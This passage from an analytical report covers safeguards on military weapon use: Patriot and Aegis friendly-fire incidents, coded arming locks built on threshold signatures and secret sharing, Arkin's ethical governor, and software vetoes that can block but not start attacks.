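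If poor training was the main problem, a second approver with the same training would probably have trusted the same symbol. A second approver could even make matters worse. Hawley says operators need several years of full-time work to become properly competent, so an army that doubles the number of approvers without training more experts will have to give some of those jobs to novices.

Kahn and colleagues instead emphasize the organization, comparing the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air-defense system. The two systems have similar automatic functions, but the services used them differently. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track and taught them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might malfunction.

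Yet in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a fighter. They had about four minutes, much longer than either estimate for the Tornado, and more people were involved. The Navy's caution about IFF also had limits. Under a 1991 training manual, sailors who were short of time and received no correct reply had to assume that the aircraft was an enemy, which is close to what the Patriot crew did.

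Ding describes another possible cause of the Vincennes error. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the wrong plane. Any scheme with several keyholders faces a similar danger, because the keyholders may be checking different targets without knowing it.

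The Army-Navy comparison is only weak evidence about which approach is safer, since it rests on a few accidents in very different settings. It does show that a skeptical culture and extra people don't guarantee a correct decision.

Ding blames the way the military buys software. The Patriot's developers specified requirements, designed the system, built it and then tested it, so soldiers had little say until changes were expensive. Tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the flaw or taught operators about it. IFF had also performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a proper fix. On this view, a second approver intervenes too late, whereas narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would have prevented the false alarm.

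Hawley and Ding agree on much of this, and Hawley also traces the crews' mistakes to design decisions made years earlier. They disagree mainly about whether better crews could have helped. Ding doubts it, because the operators had so little time and information. For the Tornado, the answer depends on how long the Patriot crew had to decide, which is disputed. If it was 10 seconds, Ding is probably right, but with a minute, an expert crew might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself.

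The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to blame on the original developers, since field units had improvised the standby procedure that turned a preparatory order into a launch. Ding accepts that interference between radars would have been hard to find during development. But soldiers could have found the flaw in the standby procedure in an afternoon of simulated attacks. A force that adds a key to an existing weapon needs to test that key in every mode crews might use.

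### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, made the most drastic reform. After the second shootdown, it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Every engagement now needed approval from someone with a wider view of the airspace, which gave the force a real second keyholder. But Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because crews often had too little time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

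The Army also replaced the standby procedure with a software setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls this a step back from fully automated operation. The setting has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the earlier drawback.

To address the crew's narrow view, the Army also tried a new fire coordination center in the battalion command post. The center, modeled on the combat information centers of Aegis ships, would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in vans. But Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test of the new arrangement and upgraded software. The test unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard.

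Training was the hardest thing to reform. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught soldiers how to question the system's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and routine reassignments still took operators out of their jobs before they became proficient. Units bought new training equipment without adopting the more demanding teaching methods that Hawley's team had designed for it. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

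The British inquiry led the head of RAF Strike Command to recommend two cheaper safeguards, neither of which adds a decision for the soldiers on the ground. One was to check each aircraft's IFF by radio challenge after takeoff. The other was to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning, which would have let the crew follow the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

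### From the Red Sea to the Strait of Hormuz

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Its crew had been defending against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles hit a jet, whose two aviators ejected, and the other missed.

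The Navy's investigation found that the shootdown was avoidable. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the team in the combat information center "was unable to help him regain it", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. At 11:25 p.m., in the same two minutes as the launches, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Someone in the group had the right information, but not in time to protect the first jet.

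The ship had rejoined operations in the Red Sea only three days earlier and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Like the Patriot battery near Kuwait, the ship lacked a good picture of friendly aircraft, but it had many more people who could have objected. A second keyholder has to be able to spot an error and willing to contradict a captain.

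The 2026 war with Iran brought more cases, though no full inquiry into them was public by early December. In early March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. Central Command initially blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which suggested a ground battery, but a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles at the jets, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. Iranian pilots later claimed that their own raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion, as Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026*. If the reports about the Kuwaiti jet are right, one pilot shot down all three aircraft after misidentifying them, and there may have been no automated decision involved.

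On December 4, another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon now uses that phrase instead of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The phrase does not specify whether the mistake was in the identification, the communications or the weapon.

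### Would a Patriot escape senior review?

Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003, but it would probably exempt a new weapon like the Patriot from its senior review. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would not apply, because the Patriot also has an automatic mode. The exemption for operator-supervised defense fits better, because an operator can stop an engagement in automatic mode, the targets are materiel, and a ballistic missile attack is sudden.

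Other parts of the test are less clear. A crew with less than 10 seconds may not have time to stop a wrongful engagement, even if it formally can. A battery protecting itself or an air base seems to be providing local defense of an installation with personnel, but one protecting troops in the field, as the second battery was on April 2, may not be. The exemption also sets no maximum radius for "local", although in 2003 the coalition wanted each Patriot to defend a large area.

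For a Patriot exempt from review, the Pentagon would skip checks that bear directly on both shootdowns. One check is whether operators can understand the controls and see the weapon's status. On April 2, the tactical director apparently could not do this well enough to foresee a launch. The Patriot was built for heavy attacks, so using it among thousands of friendly flights might also count as a substantial change that requires a new review.

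Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing, but Patriot testers had found the anti-radiation missile flaw and nobody corrected it. Senior review would have given three officials outside the program the power to refuse approval.

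## Could conventional munitions carry a coded arming lock?

A *coded arming lock* keeps a munition or drone from arming without a valid authorization, much as a permissive action link (PAL) does for a nuclear bomb. When a brigade limits a drone search to 30 minutes, or a Patriot crew switches to a mode in which it must approve each shot, the limit depends on the unit choosing the right settings. A coded lock would take that choice away from the unit. Engineers have most of the parts, and American officials were asking about cruder versions by 1985, but nobody has publicly documented a conventional weapon in service with a true equivalent of the PAL.

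### What fuzes already prevent

Munitions do have another kind of lock, a safety and arming device in the fuze that keeps the warhead from arming during shipping, handling and storage. American fuzes must meet the military standard MIL-STD-1316, which requires at least two independent safety features, released by different physical conditions. At least one of those conditions must arise after the launch begins. In many missiles, one feature releases only when the device senses launch acceleration. Fuzes of the First World War mostly relied on a single mechanism, and designers began requiring two separate conditions during the Second World War, according to the briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024).

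*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a guide for new Navy engineers, explains why two safety features are better than one very good one. The safety system may fail at most once in a million opportunities before arming begins. Demonstrating that directly would take about three million trials without a failure. If there are two features and each fails at most once in 1,000 opportunities, a few thousand trials of each are enough, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. As with human keyholders, the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Two mechanical locks in the same housing are not fully independent, since a broken housing could release both. Fowler reported that the Navy had put more than 175,000 safety and arming devices of one series into service since 1957 without a safety failure.

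Like the sensing devices in nuclear warheads, these features cannot stop a thief who fires a stolen missile. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) reproduces the standard's foreword, which calls for safety in "assembly, handling, storage, transportation, and disposal" and does not mention unauthorized use.

The fuze rules affect where a coded lock could go. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) described a planned revision under which the logic that controls arming should do nothing else and should be isolated from the munition's other functions. Fowler also warned that adding functions to a safety device makes a satisfactory design much harder to find. A coded lock therefore belongs outside the fuze, perhaps in the mission computer or launcher. The warhead would arm only if the lock had accepted an authorization and the fuze had separately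 sensed a launch, so a bug in the lock could not arm a munition in a truck.

### Building the lock

The brigade in the earlier example sends twelve drones after six howitzers. With a coded lock, its headquarters would write a short digital file listing the drones' serial numbers, the corners of the 4-by-5-kilometer search area, a 40-minute window and one target class, tracked howitzers. The file could also name the version of the recognition software that passed senior review, so that a drone running a later, unreviewed version would not arm.

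Headquarters would then sign the file. A *digital signature* is a number that a computer calculates from a file and a secret *private key*. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature but cannot produce one. If someone changes a single digit of the file, say to enlarge the search area, the check fails. The drones need to store only the public key, so an enemy who captures a drone gets no key that could authorize the others.

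Before launch, each drone would make four checks:

1. The signature matches the file.
2. The drone's own serial number is on the list.
3. The current time is inside the window.
4. The software version and the list of permitted targets match the file.

In flight, the lock would keep the warhead from arming outside the search area or after the window closed.

Some of these checks are more reliable than others. A drone is unlikely to misread its own serial number, but its clock and position may depend on satellite signals that an enemy can disrupt. The target class is the hardest to enforce, because the lock can restrict the software to howitzers but can't detect when the software mistakes a tractor for one. The signature proves that the keyholders approved the order, but they may still have been wrong to approve it.

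The most detailed public study of such locks, Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), recommends that an authorization contain more than approval, ideally encrypted data that the weapon needs in order to work, such as settings for its guidance system. The idea comes from the PAL, which at its simplest has one box inside the weapon and another that supplies the missing information, so neither box is useful without the other.

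### Splitting the key among three officers

If one officer held the private key, that officer alone could unlock every drone. *Secret sharing* divides a key so that, for example, any two of three people can reconstruct it, but one person alone learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described the method in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. A straight line is enough to show how it works.

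Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, which crosses the vertical axis at the key. Each officer receives the height of the line at one point:

- Officer A, at x = 1, receives 11.
- Officer B, at x = 2, receives 15.
- Officer C, at x = 3, receives 19.

Two points determine a line, so A and B together can work out that it rises by 4 at each step and that its height at x = 0 is 11 − 4 = 7. Officer A alone knows only one point, and a line through one point can cross the vertical axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with a single share.

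This arrangement still works if one share is lost and another is stolen. For example, if a shell destroys C's share and a spy copies A's, A and B can still reconstruct the key, but the spy cannot.

Reconstructing the key, however, leaves the whole key on one computer. A *threshold signature* avoids this. Each officer's device uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and another computer combines the parts. In a toy version, the order is the number 5 and its signature is 5 × 7 = 35. A sends 5 × 11 = 55 and B sends 5 × 15 = 75. Extending the line back to zero means doubling A's number and subtracting B's, which gives the correct signature, 110 − 75 = 35, without any device calculating the key. Anyone could divide these numbers by 5 to find the secrets, so real schemes mix in fresh random numbers and use operations that are impractical to reverse.

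*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) fully specifies one such scheme. According to *FROST* (Crites, Gouvea and colleagues, 2026), the scheme's output is interchangeable with a signature from EdDSA, a common one-signer method. A drone could therefore check it with ordinary software and one public key. If an officer is killed or transferred, headquarters can issue new key shares without modifying the drones.

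However, the finished signature does not show which two officers approved, so the system has to record that separately. A simpler design would store three public keys in each drone and require two ordinary signatures. That identifies the approvers, but the drones must be updated whenever personnel change, which is tolerable with fifty drones but much harder with fifty thousand.

Government standards are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit designs to the US standards institute for public analysis, which may later lead to recommendations. The call includes threshold versions of newer signatures that, unlike EdDSA, should resist quantum computers. That resistance hardly matters for a drone that flies within a month of leaving the factory, but it may matter for a missile that spends decades in storage.

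### Expiry and a record

The brigade's authorization lapses after 40 minutes. A second authorization, covering possession, could last longer, so that a drone would stop accepting missions if its owner had not renewed it within, say, 30 days. Small Arms Survey notes that designers would have to choose between a week, a month and a year, and decide what a weapon should do after repeated wrong codes. Disabling the weapon would penalize honest mistakes, while leaving it working would give a thief more tries. Digital signatures largely remove that dilemma, because a thief has practically no chance of guessing one, even with many tries.

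The last component is a record that nobody can alter without detection. The best-developed proposal is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at Princeton, and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. They wanted a treaty requiring a human decision for each attack. Such a treaty is hard to verify because whether a drone is autonomous can depend only on its software, which armies would not let foreigners inspect and could change after an inspection anyway. The paper therefore proposes checking after an attack whether it was under human control.

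In this scheme, the weapon requires two physical keys, one carried by the operator and one by the responsible commander. The operator's console saves a file containing both people's identities, what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A computer reduces this file to a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. A similar box on the weapon records the time of firing, which must come after the command.

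International inspectors collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics. Months later they can request the full file on an attack and check that it produces the same hash. They might choose attacks at random, or because a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly have controlled.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds a variant in which weapons that destroy themselves when they attack would send their data to the control station first. He considers the extra cost negligible and lack of political will the main obstacle, but says researchers still need to build and test the system and study ways of cheating. An American commission on AI had called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended work on the problem.

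A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but the record would be valid even if the officer had only glanced at the target before approving it. The brigade's drones would also violate Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty, even if officers signed the mission carefully, because software chooses the individual howitzers. An army could still use the same boxes for its own investigations. Because the drones are destroyed in their attacks, the console would have to store each authorization before launch.

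### Missiles for rebels

Most of the public debate about locks on conventional weapons has concerned shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can carry and use to bring down an airliner. In 1985 Michael Pillsbury, a Pentagon official who wanted to send American Stingers to Afghan rebels, asked the factory's engineers for batteries that would die after two or three years. He concluded that the engineers could do anything given enough time but "nothing in 30 days" (Chalian, 2012, *Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?*). Some of the Stingers that went to Afghanistan reportedly had expiring batteries. After the war, the United States offered $100,000 or more for each missile but recovered only a few dozen.

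In 2003 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms exports, agreed that members should build "launch control features" into new shoulder-fired missiles as the technology became available, without making the missiles less effective for their legal users. In 2015 Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, found that apparently no such missile had a secure launch control. One reason was that most producers had not introduced a new model since the agreement.

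The Syrian civil war revived the idea. In 2012 the military analyst Anthony Cordesman proposed supplying rebels with missiles that had short-lived batteries, needed a code and worked only inside Syria. Two former State Department officials, Elliott Abrams and Anne-Marie Slaughter, supported such limits, but former Army officers who had worked with the Stinger did not support them. Robert Drolet, a former Stinger program manager, thought a location lock was probably feasible but costly, and that the war might end before it was ready. He also thought the consequences would be dire if the lock failed. The Daily Beast described a version closer to a PAL, in which the operator sends a request code and a higher authority sends back a code that enables the missile for a set period.

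The CIA may have gone further. In 2019 Jos Wetzels, a Dutch security researcher, argued in *Harry Potter and the Not-So-Smart Proxy War* that Protego, a project described in leaked agency documents, was more likely a lock for weapons supplied to proxy forces than the assassination tool WikiLeaks had suspected. The lock would have restricted the use of shoulder-fired missiles to a particular time and place, according to The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies*. Outside experts found this plausible. Wetzels could not tell whether the design was ever built, and the CIA declined to comment, so Protego is evidence of interest in such a lock but not that one exists.

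Armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa were still acquiring these missiles in 2024, according to AFP's *Portable missiles proliferating in Mideast, N.Africa* (2024). A lock on new missiles would not affect the thousands already in circulation.

### Zittrain's kill switch

In 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American tanks, helicopters and antiaircraft guns that had belonged to three Iraqi army divisions. Jonathan Zittrain, who directed a Harvard center on the internet and society, argued in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014) that it was past time to consider building remote kill switches into such weapons. He compared this to the feature that lets an owner disable a stolen iPhone.

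The mechanism he described in most detail was an expiry date. A weapon would stop working after a certain day unless it received a signed renewal by satellite, and renewals would arrive routinely unless someone reported the weapon stolen. In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he pointed out that an enemy who broke into the renewal system could at most keep a weapon working too long, whereas one who took over a radio off switch could shut down an army's tanks in the middle of a battle. But an enemy could still make weapons expire by blocking genuine renewals, so owners would need to renew well before the deadline, preferably with a cable as a backup.

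Zittrain limited the proposal to medium and heavy weapons, because the world already has too many small arms for kill switches on new ones to matter much. He also acknowledged that governments that trusted the switches might export more weapons, which would leave the world worse off if the switches proved easy to get around.

### Approving before launch or during flight

A coded lock can enforce approval at either of two points, and jamming affects them very differently.

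If the brigade's officers sign before launch, a technician loads the authorization by cable together with the route. The crew can check on the ground that the drone has accepted it and correct any mistake. The drone then needs no radio link for its authorization, so jamming cannot block it. Jamming can still disrupt the satellite signals that the drone uses to check its position. The officers also cannot reliably revoke the authorization after launch. If a family takes shelter near a howitzer while the link is down, the authorization ends only when it expires.

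Authorization during flight would let the officers see that howitzer before approving the strike. The drone finds it, sends an image and waits. If two of the three officers approve, their devices produce a signature that is valid only for that target and for perhaps 20 seconds. FROST requires two rounds of messages between the signers, which take little time compared with studying the image. But an enemy with a good jammer could block every strike by cutting the link between the drone and the officers.

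An army could authorize attacks on isolated guns before launch and require a second signature for any target near a building. This would add another software judgment, because the drone would have to recognize buildings.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed a related problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A well-designed weapon should lose permission to attack when jamming corrupts the evidence on which that permission depends, and Oktenli asked what should happen when the signal returns. His rule was that permission should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

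Suppose a drone loses permission whenever its position data becomes unreliable, and an enemy jams it for five seconds out of every ten. If one good reading restores permission, the drone regains it in every gap between pulses, perhaps based on bad data. Requiring 20 seconds of good readings and agreement from another sensor would keep the drone from regaining permission while the pulses continue.

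Oktenli proposes that designers state in advance what must be true before a weapon may navigate, track, recommend an attack or carry one out. Each authorization would be tied to the evidence behind it and would lapse if the target track or the software version changed. To test these rules, testers would jam and deceive the weapon and plot what it is permitted to do over time. This would make Directive 3000.09's requirement for realistic testing more specific, because testers could check whether the weapon lost and regained permission at the points designers had declared.

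One objection is that an enemy could jam continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full permission does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A drone that may not attack can still track its target, relay data or fly home. This is a good answer for a drone searching near civilians, but it does not remove the sanctuary. A ship facing a mass missile attack also could not safely wait 20 seconds. Oktenli accepts that different weapons need different recovery rules. The proposal has no published trial results so far.

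### Ten million drones

Managing keys for thousands of cheap weapons would be harder than the cryptography. According to Small Arms Survey, a lock requires secure key storage, equipment to reset codes, visits to a depot and a way to confirm the user's identity. Even the system that manages codes for American nuclear weapons, a far smaller stockpile, needed 14 purpose-built software and hardware tools. Public keys make the job easier because every drone in a batch can carry the same key and a single signed file can cover them all. The shares of the private key still need guarding, and somebody has to replace the public key if they leak.

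The cost of a lock matters more for cheap weapons than for expensive ones. If each lock cost $20, a country making 10 million $500 drones a year would pay $200 million a year for locks, adding 4 percent to the price of each drone. The same lock would add only 0.02 percent to the price of a $100,000 munition. The expensive munition is also more likely to search a wide area on its own, so it makes more sense to fit locks to that type first.

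A coded arming lock is generally harder to add to an older weapon than to a drone. A Stinger has no power until the operator activates its battery, which then lasts 45 seconds, and soldiers learn to fire within 10. A satellite receiver starting from nothing can take 15 minutes to find its position, which is too long for a lock that checks location only after the battery is activated. Small Arms Survey suggested putting the lock in the Stinger's friend-or-foe unit, which already goes back to headquarters every few days for new codes. A loitering drone has power, a navigation system and a mission file before it takes off, so a lock would need much less new hardware.

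### Who would trust it?

Soldiers have good reasons to dislike locks. Zittrain noted that tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle, and Fortune (2016) made the same point about launchers with PIN codes. A lock is also one more part that can fail. If a fuze works 99.5 percent of the time and a lock does too, only 99 percent of munitions will work, which doubles the failures. Headquarters could partly address these problems by having the drone confirm its authorization before takeoff, when the crew can still pick another drone. If crews still don't trust the lock, they will find ways around it, as they reportedly did with the nuclear codes.

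Captured keys are easier to plan for. With a two-of-three rule, one stolen share is not enough to authorize use, and headquarters can issue new shares that do not work with the old one. But two keyholders who ride in the same vehicle could be captured together, which would give the enemy enough shares. Small Arms Survey similarly warns that a wireless key for a missile is useless as a safeguard if a thief takes it along with the weapon.

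For exported weapons, the hardest question is who holds the keys. If the buyer holds them all, which Zittrain considered the easy case, the lock protects against theft but does not restrain the buyer's government. If the supplier holds them, he wrote, weapons become a service instead of a product, and many buyers would go elsewhere. He also imagined giving the switch to the UN Security Council, but expected that vetoes would usually block its use. Requiring both buyer and supplier to sign would recreate the dual key of the Thor missiles, with the same political appeal and a similar risk that one ally blocks the other in a crisis.

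Buyers may also fear a switch that the supplier has not mentioned. Zittrain answered that they already have reason to worry about secret switches, and that an announced one at least comes with known conditions. Publishing the design, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for their glass boxes, would also help, but it cannot prove that the chips in a delivered missile match the drawings. A buyer that wanted to be sure would have to make and install its own lock, but it could then choose to leave the lock out.

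## Can an AI system, or the company that makes it, hold the second key?

A coded lock can confirm that the right people approved a strike, but it cannot distinguish a howitzer from an ambulance. Some engineers would use software to check the target. A *machine veto* is a software check that can block a human order to fire but cannot start an attack. It responds in a fraction of a second and never gets tired, so it could hold the second key where a second officer would be too slow. The company that makes the software can also act as a keyholder of sorts, by forbidding certain uses or keeping the ability to switch the system off. In 2026, Anthropic's attempt to forbid two uses led to a long court fight with the Pentagon.

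### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype *ethical governor* in the late 2000s, with Army funding. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses an autonomous weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against a list of constraints and blocks it if the check fails.

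The constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. A *prohibition* comes from the law of war or the rules of engagement and describes a situation in which the weapon must not attack. An *obligation* comes from the rules for the particular mission and describes a target that the weapon has been ordered to attack. Each constraint has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the computer. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the weapon has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

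If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, the governor lets an attack go forward only when this expression is true:

(not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₙ)

The weapon can attack only if doing so would break no prohibition and at least one obligation applies. If nobody has entered any obligations, it can't attack anything, however lawful the target. Its confidence in identifying the target must also meet a threshold that people set before the mission.

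An attack that passes these tests must also stay within a limit on estimated collateral damage. People rate the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5. In the prototype, level 1 allowed no collateral damage, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release position that destroys the target with the least harm. If every position breaks a prohibition or causes too much damage, it moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

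### The convoy and the taxi

In one of Arkin's scenarios, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside an approved zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The necessity rating is 2. The governor works through the case as follows:

1. It turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is a convoy" and "the target is inside the zone".
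2. It finds that no prohibition applies to the convoy itself.
3. It finds that one obligation applies, because the mission's rules say that enemy convoys must be engaged.
4. It selects the bomb, which in the prototype's data has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20 percent for a Hellfire.
5. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the apartment building, which is too much damage for level 2.
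6. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill someone in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

At level 1 the governor would have blocked that attack, so what happened to the people in the taxi depended on a number somebody had entered before the flight. The software applied the rule consistently, but a person had already made the moral judgment without knowing there would be a taxi.

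Another scenario copies a real decision from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

Both tests took place entirely in simulation, with hypothetical weapon data. They also started from the assumption that the sensors could identify targets accurately, which is the hardest part of the problem. The tests therefore show only that the logic works when its inputs are right.

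### Who may overrule the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes an override that lets one operator stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The software first lists each rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to acknowledge them one by one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

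The reason for allowing an override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought leaders might break the laws of war only to avert an imminent catastrophe. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override and suggest that it "may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the weapon can err only by not firing.

The paper's logic table treats both overrides as one switch that reverses the governor's decision, a flaw that a real design would have to fix. If the governor permits an attack, the operator can flip the switch to stop it. But if the governor then detects an ambulance and withdraws its permission, the switch reverses that refusal, and the weapon can fire even though the operator flipped the switch to stop the attack. Separate controls for stopping and forcing an attack would avoid this.

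The same project produced screens that require an operator to read and accept each obligation before a mission, then type a name to accept responsibility. In the reported trial, an experimenter acted as a new user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared. The trial does not show whether soldiers would read the warnings or click through them, as most people do with software licenses.

### A veto that only protects

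Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that Arkin's governor is meant to do too much. In their design, people choose the target through the normal process, and the weapon aborts only if it unexpectedly detects something protected, such as a red cross, a listed religious site or a signal of surrender. The weapon doesn't weigh civilian harm against military necessity, and it records each refusal for later review.

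This veto would protect far fewer people. It might have blocked the attack on the funeral, if the cemetery was on its list, but it would not have protected the taxi. Nor would it have protected the family in the farmhouse beside the howitzer, because a farmhouse carries no protected sign. But its designers have to solve a much smaller problem, and a commander can predict when it will block an attack.

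A list of protected places is only useful if it is current and someone has loaded it. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where an American gunship killed 42 people in 2015. But the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. A governor without that list would have had little information to identify the hospital as protected. The better safeguard in that case would be a weapon that does not arm until someone has loaded a current list.

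The source of the list also matters, as the Minab school illustrates. A missile that checked its target against the same outdated database the planners used would have continued toward the school. A separate list of schools, compiled from public maps or an education ministry's records, might have stopped it.

### Signs that machines can read

A protective emblem works better with a veto if a sensor can recognize it reliably. An annex to the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already provides for medical aircraft to identify themselves with a flashing blue light, a radio signal or a radar transponder code. More recently, the ICRC has been developing a *digital emblem*, mainly to mark the computers and data of hospitals and aid workers so that hackers working for armed forces will leave them alone.

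A similar emblem could protect buildings and vehicles from weapons. A trusted body could digitally sign a short message containing a hospital's coordinates and an expiry date, just as headquarters could sign a drone's mission file, and the hospital could then broadcast it. An army that copied the message and broadcast it from an ammunition depot would not protect the depot, because the coordinates would be wrong. Ambulances would be harder to protect because they move and would need new messages.

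But broadcasting would show an enemy that deliberately attacks hospitals exactly where to find them, so hospitals in some wars would have good reason to turn the signal off. A veto system should therefore never treat a missing emblem as evidence that a building is a legitimate target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a similar mistake when it took a missing radio reply as evidence of a threat.

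### Software that overrides fighter pilots

Armed forces already let software overrule a person in at least one life-and-death situation. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands back control. Pilots usually fail to react because they have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

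By the early 2020s the system had saved more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. Its designers gave it three priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interfering with low-level flying. The system therefore intervenes only at almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can still override it.

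The case shows that crews will accept software with authority over them if it rarely interferes and plainly helps. But the conditions were unusually favorable: mountains are fixed and undisguised, a needless pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds, and the pilot wants the software to succeed. An officer whose strike the software has just vetoed may believe it is protecting the enemy.

### Why a veto is safer than a trigger

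If the software has only a veto, an attack requires authorization from both a person and the software, but if the software has the power to fire, authorization from either is enough. Software errors mostly cause missed attacks under the first arrangement, while under the second they add wrong attacks to those that people already make.

The earlier model of 1,000 requests gives a rough estimate of a veto's value. In that model, one officer approves 810 valid attacks and 5 bad ones. Suppose a veto blocks two of the bad attacks, because they would hit protected sites, and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the valid ones, or about eight. The veto is then worth having if a bad attack is more than about four times as harmful as a missed valid one. The threshold for a second officer was 17 times. If the veto wrongly blocks 5 percent of valid attacks, its threshold rises to about 20 times, making it less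 worthwhile than a second officer.

The calculation assumes that the officer remains as careful as before. If the officer relaxes, expecting the software to catch mistakes, and approves 10 percent of bad requests instead of 5, ten bad requests reach the veto. It blocks four, so six wrong attacks go ahead, one more than with no veto. Galliott and Scholz worry about this effect with ambitious systems like Arkin's, whose operators might gradually lose the habit of making moral decisions. They think a narrow veto avoids the problem because normal targeting continues. That is plausible, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people might still treat the absence of a veto as approval.

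One precaution would be to tell officers nothing when the veto finds no protected sign, and to keep measuring how many bad requests they approve without its help. If that number rises, the veto is making them careless.

### Rules, sensors and deception

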